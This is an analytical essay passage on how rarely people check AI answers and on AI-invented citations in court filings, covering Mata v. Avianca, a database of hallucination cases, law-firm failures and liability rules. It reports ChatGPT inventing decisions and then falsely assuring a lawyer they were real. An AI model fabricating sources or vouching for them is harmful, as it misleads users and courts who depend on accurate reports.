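People in experiments open sources more often, but still less than half the time. In the experiment with Theta, participants opened sources for about 26% of the answers that had them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one and 45 opened one every time. Yazan and colleagues similarly found that some people checked everything and others nothing.

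Before their main experiment, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT on a video call while thinking aloud. They checked the sources about 64% of the time when ChatGPT provided them. Being observed may make people more careful, so laboratory figures may overstate how often people check when they are alone.

Clicks are an imperfect measure of checking because people may already know the answer, search for it separately, or learn enough from the title of a link. In the experiment with medical questions, software recorded a click on a source for about a third of the answers, but participants said they had used their own reading of the sources for about two thirds. Some may have exaggerated. Others had read only the list of links, and one said that if a link's title agreed with the AI, "I assumed it was the right answer".

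People can also open a source and still miss an error. In the experiment with Theta, people who opened a source spent about twice as long on the question as those who did not. But when Theta's answer was wrong, only 37.0% of those who opened a source reached the right answer, compared with 24.2% of the others. Most of the people who clicked opened a relevant page but still followed the error. The 13-point difference may overstate the benefit of clicking, since people who already doubted an answer were probably more likely to open its sources.

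Surveys avoid some of these problems but depend on people's memory and honesty. Ryser and colleagues cite a global survey in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without verifying it, and another in which fewer than a third of users regularly checked. The 66% could include both people who skip the check once a month and people who never check.

Neither kind of figure shows whether people check when it matters. Ryser and colleagues asked 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their own use of ChatGPT. About one in nine described adjusting their trust to the situation. One participant trusted it completely "if it's ok to be wrong", but only 70% to 80% when the answer had to be correct. Browsing data cannot show whether people check more when an answer has to be correct, because the data do not include what depended on the answer.

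## Invented citations in court filings and the duty to check

When a lawyer cites an earlier decision, the judge may rely on it and the opposing side will look for a flaw in it. Anyone who has the citation can look the decision up in a minute or two, often for free. Lawyers know this, and they know that courts punish false citations. If people check AI output when checking is easy and errors have serious consequences, lawyers can be expected to check the citations it gives them.

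### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca because a metal serving cart hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca argued that Mata had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the deadline, but he had always practised in state courts and did not know this area of law. He turned to ChatGPT after Fastcase, a legal database, did not help, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*.

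Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) describes how ChatGPT invented several decisions, including Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, and how Schwartz put them in a filing dated 1 March 2023. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca read it for style but did not look up any of the cases.

Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of the cases. The court could not find several of them either, and in April it ordered LoDuca to supply copies. Schwartz prepared excerpts of all but one, and LoDuca submitted them. Castel called the legal analysis in the Varghese decision "gibberish". The decision began with a claim about a man's death and then turned to a passenger who had missed an overbooked flight.

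Schwartz had tried to find the full Varghese decision and failed. Castel could not tell whether he had searched before the first filing or only before the second, but either way Schwartz kept quiet about it. He had assumed the case was unpublished or hard to access, and testified that he "just never thought it could be made up."

He had also asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was a real case and whether the others were fake. It replied that they were real and that he could find them in legal databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis. This reply did not verify the cases, because a model that has invented a case can also invent the confirmation.

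Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly and ordered them to write to Mata and to the judges whose names appeared on the fake decisions. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool. He found bad faith because the lawyers had avoided the truth and misled the court, and he wrote that the record would look "quite different" if they had admitted the problem in March or April.

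The invented cases got past both lawyers. Schwartz trusted ChatGPT too much, at least at first, and LoDuca mistakenly trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years.

### What the count of cases shows

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods. It listed 206 cases in July 2025 (NPR, 2025) and 2,334 by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The number of cases per quarter has fallen in 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models. He told Robert that he does not think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

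The decline may be smaller than it looks, because cases often reach the database late. The database held 2,184 cases on 10 October, according to Vaquill (2026), so it grew by 150 in about six weeks. Only 117 cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions must come from earlier quarters. The figures for recent quarters will probably rise further.

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, along with a few in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. An error enters the database only if it reaches a court, somebody notices it, the judge writes about it, and Charlotin learns of the decision. About two thirds of the cases come from the United States, partly because American court records are easier to search. A separate British list, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake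 Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 cases in October, but it includes suspected cases.

A falling count could mean that models invent fewer cases, that lawyers catch more of them before filing, or that judges have stopped remarking on them. The database covers part of the result of the earlier formula, *E* × (1 − *c* × *d*), but does not measure *E*, *c* or *d*.

The database also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers have prepared with AI. Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, estimates in *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* that there has been one documented American case for every 41,000 lawsuits filed since January 2023. With the 1,492 American cases that Vaquill reports for October, the same calculation gives about one in 27,000. Neither figure is an error rate for AI, because many of those lawsuits didn't involve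 it.

Researchers can measure invented references more fully in scientific papers, because they can check every reference in a large collection, not just those that drew complaints. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, and conservatively estimates that 146,932 invented references appeared in 2025 alone. Journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of them. A similar audit of court filings would show how many invented cases have gone unnoticed.

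Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that a real case will pass a search for its citation even if it does not support the lawyer's argument. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, quotes an American appeals court's observation in February that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes". If models now invent fewer cases but misdescribe more real ones, a count of invented cases could fall without filings becoming more accurate.

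### Large firms, prosecutors and judges

Most of the lawyers in the database seem to come from small practices. *Where AI hallucinations are actually hurting people* (2026) reports that 90% of sanctioned filings came from solo lawyers and small firms. These lawyers may file a large share of all court papers or use cheaper tools, so the figure does not show that they check less than large firms do.

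Large firms make the same mistake. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street firm that advises OpenAI, apologized to a New York bankruptcy judge for hallucinations in an emergency motion. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026) describes the firm's safeguards, which included two required training modules and a manual with the instruction to "trust nothing and verify everything". The lawyers had not followed the AI policy, and the firm's ordinary citation review then missed the errors, including some that people had made without AI. There were about 40 corrections. The opposing firm noticed the errors, which included a case that did not exist, according to Legal Cheek (2026).

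Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. After learning that quotations in his filing did not exist, he submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500. He knew that AI makes mistakes and knew where this one was, but he apparently still did not check his argument against the decisions.

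In Britain, a senior prosecutor cited an invented case to the High Court. The blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that the case came from an AI response during an internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory". Someone who runs an ordinary search may not think of the result as AI output that needs checking.

Judges have made similar errors. In 2025, two American federal judges withdrew rulings that their staff had used AI to help draft. Both judges explained that the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

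### Why a cheap check still fails

Under the earlier rule, checking a citation is worthwhile when *q* × *L* × *d* > *C*. Suppose looking up a citation takes two minutes and exposes 95% of invented cases, and each one that gets through causes the lawyer 40 hours of work and trouble. Checking is then worthwhile if more than about one citation in 1,100 is invented. If the lawyer must spend 20 minutes reading the decision to see whether it supports the argument, the threshold rises to about one in 110.

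UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, even though they retrieve real documents. Newer tools are probably better, but they would have to be far better to justify skipping a two-minute check.

The lawyer also suffers from the error personally, unlike an employee whose customer bears the loss. Penalties can be much higher than in Mata. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York judge who ended a lawyer's case and ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations. Failing to check citations is therefore hard to defend as a sensible use of time, but it may have causes other than excessive trust in machines.

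Time pressure is one alternative explanation. The Sullivan & Cromwell filing was an emergency motion. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that three lawyers in a Delaware case broke professional rules over a brief with invented authorities, but the judge sanctioned only two of them. The third, a local lawyer, took responsibility for the brief even though he had received it at the last minute.

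The Delaware case also involves delegation, which may matter more than haste. LoDuca had weeks to look up the cases. When one person drafts a document and another signs it, each can assume that the other has checked it. The signer may not know that the drafter used AI, and then the signer's opinion of AI can't affect how carefully they read the draft, which would go unchecked just as a junior lawyer's would.

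Citation checking may have been poor before AI. A lawyer who copied a citation from an old brief without reading the decision usually got away with it, because the decision existed. With AI, the same habit can put an invented case before a judge. Hundreds of invented cases therefore don't show that lawyers have become less careful. To show that, researchers would need to compare how many of the cited decisions lawyers opened before and after they started using AI, or how many they open when a chatbot wrote the draft and when a junior colleague did.

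Mata contains clear evidence of misplaced trust in a machine, since Schwartz assumed the database was incomplete when his search failed. By 2026, few lawyers could still have believed that chatbots never invent cases. A judge quoted in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) wrote that ignorance of the risks "is no longer an excuse". Later failures look more like what happened at the Romanian hospital, where staff distrusted AI drafts but did not check all of them closely.

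### Who is responsible for the error

Lawyers in American federal courts must make reasonable inquiries before they sign a filing, whether the material came from a junior colleague, a database or a chatbot. This duty is older than AI, but some courts have added more specific rules. UNC Law Library describes one that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". The accuracy requirement covers misdescribed cases, which are harder to catch than invented ones.

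A company that deploys a chatbot can be responsible to a person who believes its false statements. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a customer whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot wrongly told him he could apply for the reduction after buying his ticket. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, responsible for its own actions. Blanchard and colleagues recount that a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible, even though the correct policy was elsewhere on its website.

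The Air Canada chatbot's answer linked to the page with the correct policy, so the customer could have checked it with one click. The tribunal saw no reason he should have known that one part of the airline's website was more reliable than another, and awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. Unlike Schwartz, who had a professional duty to check other sources, the customer was already asking the organization that set the policy.

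The European Union's AI Act puts duties on providers and users of high-risk systems before anything has gone wrong. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output, override it, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Organizations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The high-risk category includes AI that helps judges research and interpret the law, but not a lawyer's use of a chatbot to write a brief.

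Article 14 does not apply yet. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems in an amending law published in July 2026, summarized in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for judges, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have the technical standards first. Those standards will matter because just making people aware of automation bias would probably help only somewhat, as it did in Skitka's flight simulator experiment.

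American law on medical software relies on a similar idea. Some software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device, but only if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. The exemption does not require clinicians to carry out that review. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026, treats automation bias as a particular concern in urgent decisions, when clinicians have little time to consider other information. The revised guidance is more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

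### Does a duty to check protect people?

A duty to check assigns the work to the filing lawyer, who can do it with little effort. A client cannot easily judge a brief, and the opposing side should not have to pay lawyers to search for decisions that do not exist. The duty can also help after false citations have been filed, as when the New York order for $39,000 made the lawyer responsible pay those who had found them. Firms that expect such penalties have a reason to build a citation check into their filing process, which should work better than relying on each lawyer's memory and diligence.

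Critics reply that under a duty to check, people can be blamed for failing at something they could never do well. According to the Guardian report, most of this year's British cases involved people without lawyers, often in employment tribunals. Riana Pfefferkorn, who analysed Charlotin's database for Stanford, writes in a passage quoted by Willison (2025) that most Americans cannot afford a lawyer, so it is "no wonder" that people who represent themselves depend on free or cheap AI tools. They can search for a citation, but they may not be able to tell whether a real decision supports their argument. Blaming only these users also gives the companies that sell the tools less reason to improve them.

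This objection is weak when a lawyer cites a case that does not exist. It is much stronger when a tenant or an employee misunderstands a real case, and stronger still for a patient at home, who may have nothing like a citation to look up. A duty to check seems fair when the person has the time and knowledge to do it and can consult a source other than the AI. Otherwise, the organization that supplied the answer is usually better placed to prevent the error or pay for it.

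Courts could also do some of the checking. Charlotin has built a program that looks for hallucinated references, and a court could run a similar program on every filing and send back a list of the citations it could not find. This would help people without lawyers most and cost them almost nothing. The list would not show whether the remaining cases support the filer's argument, and some lawyers might take a clean result as a reason not to read the decisions.
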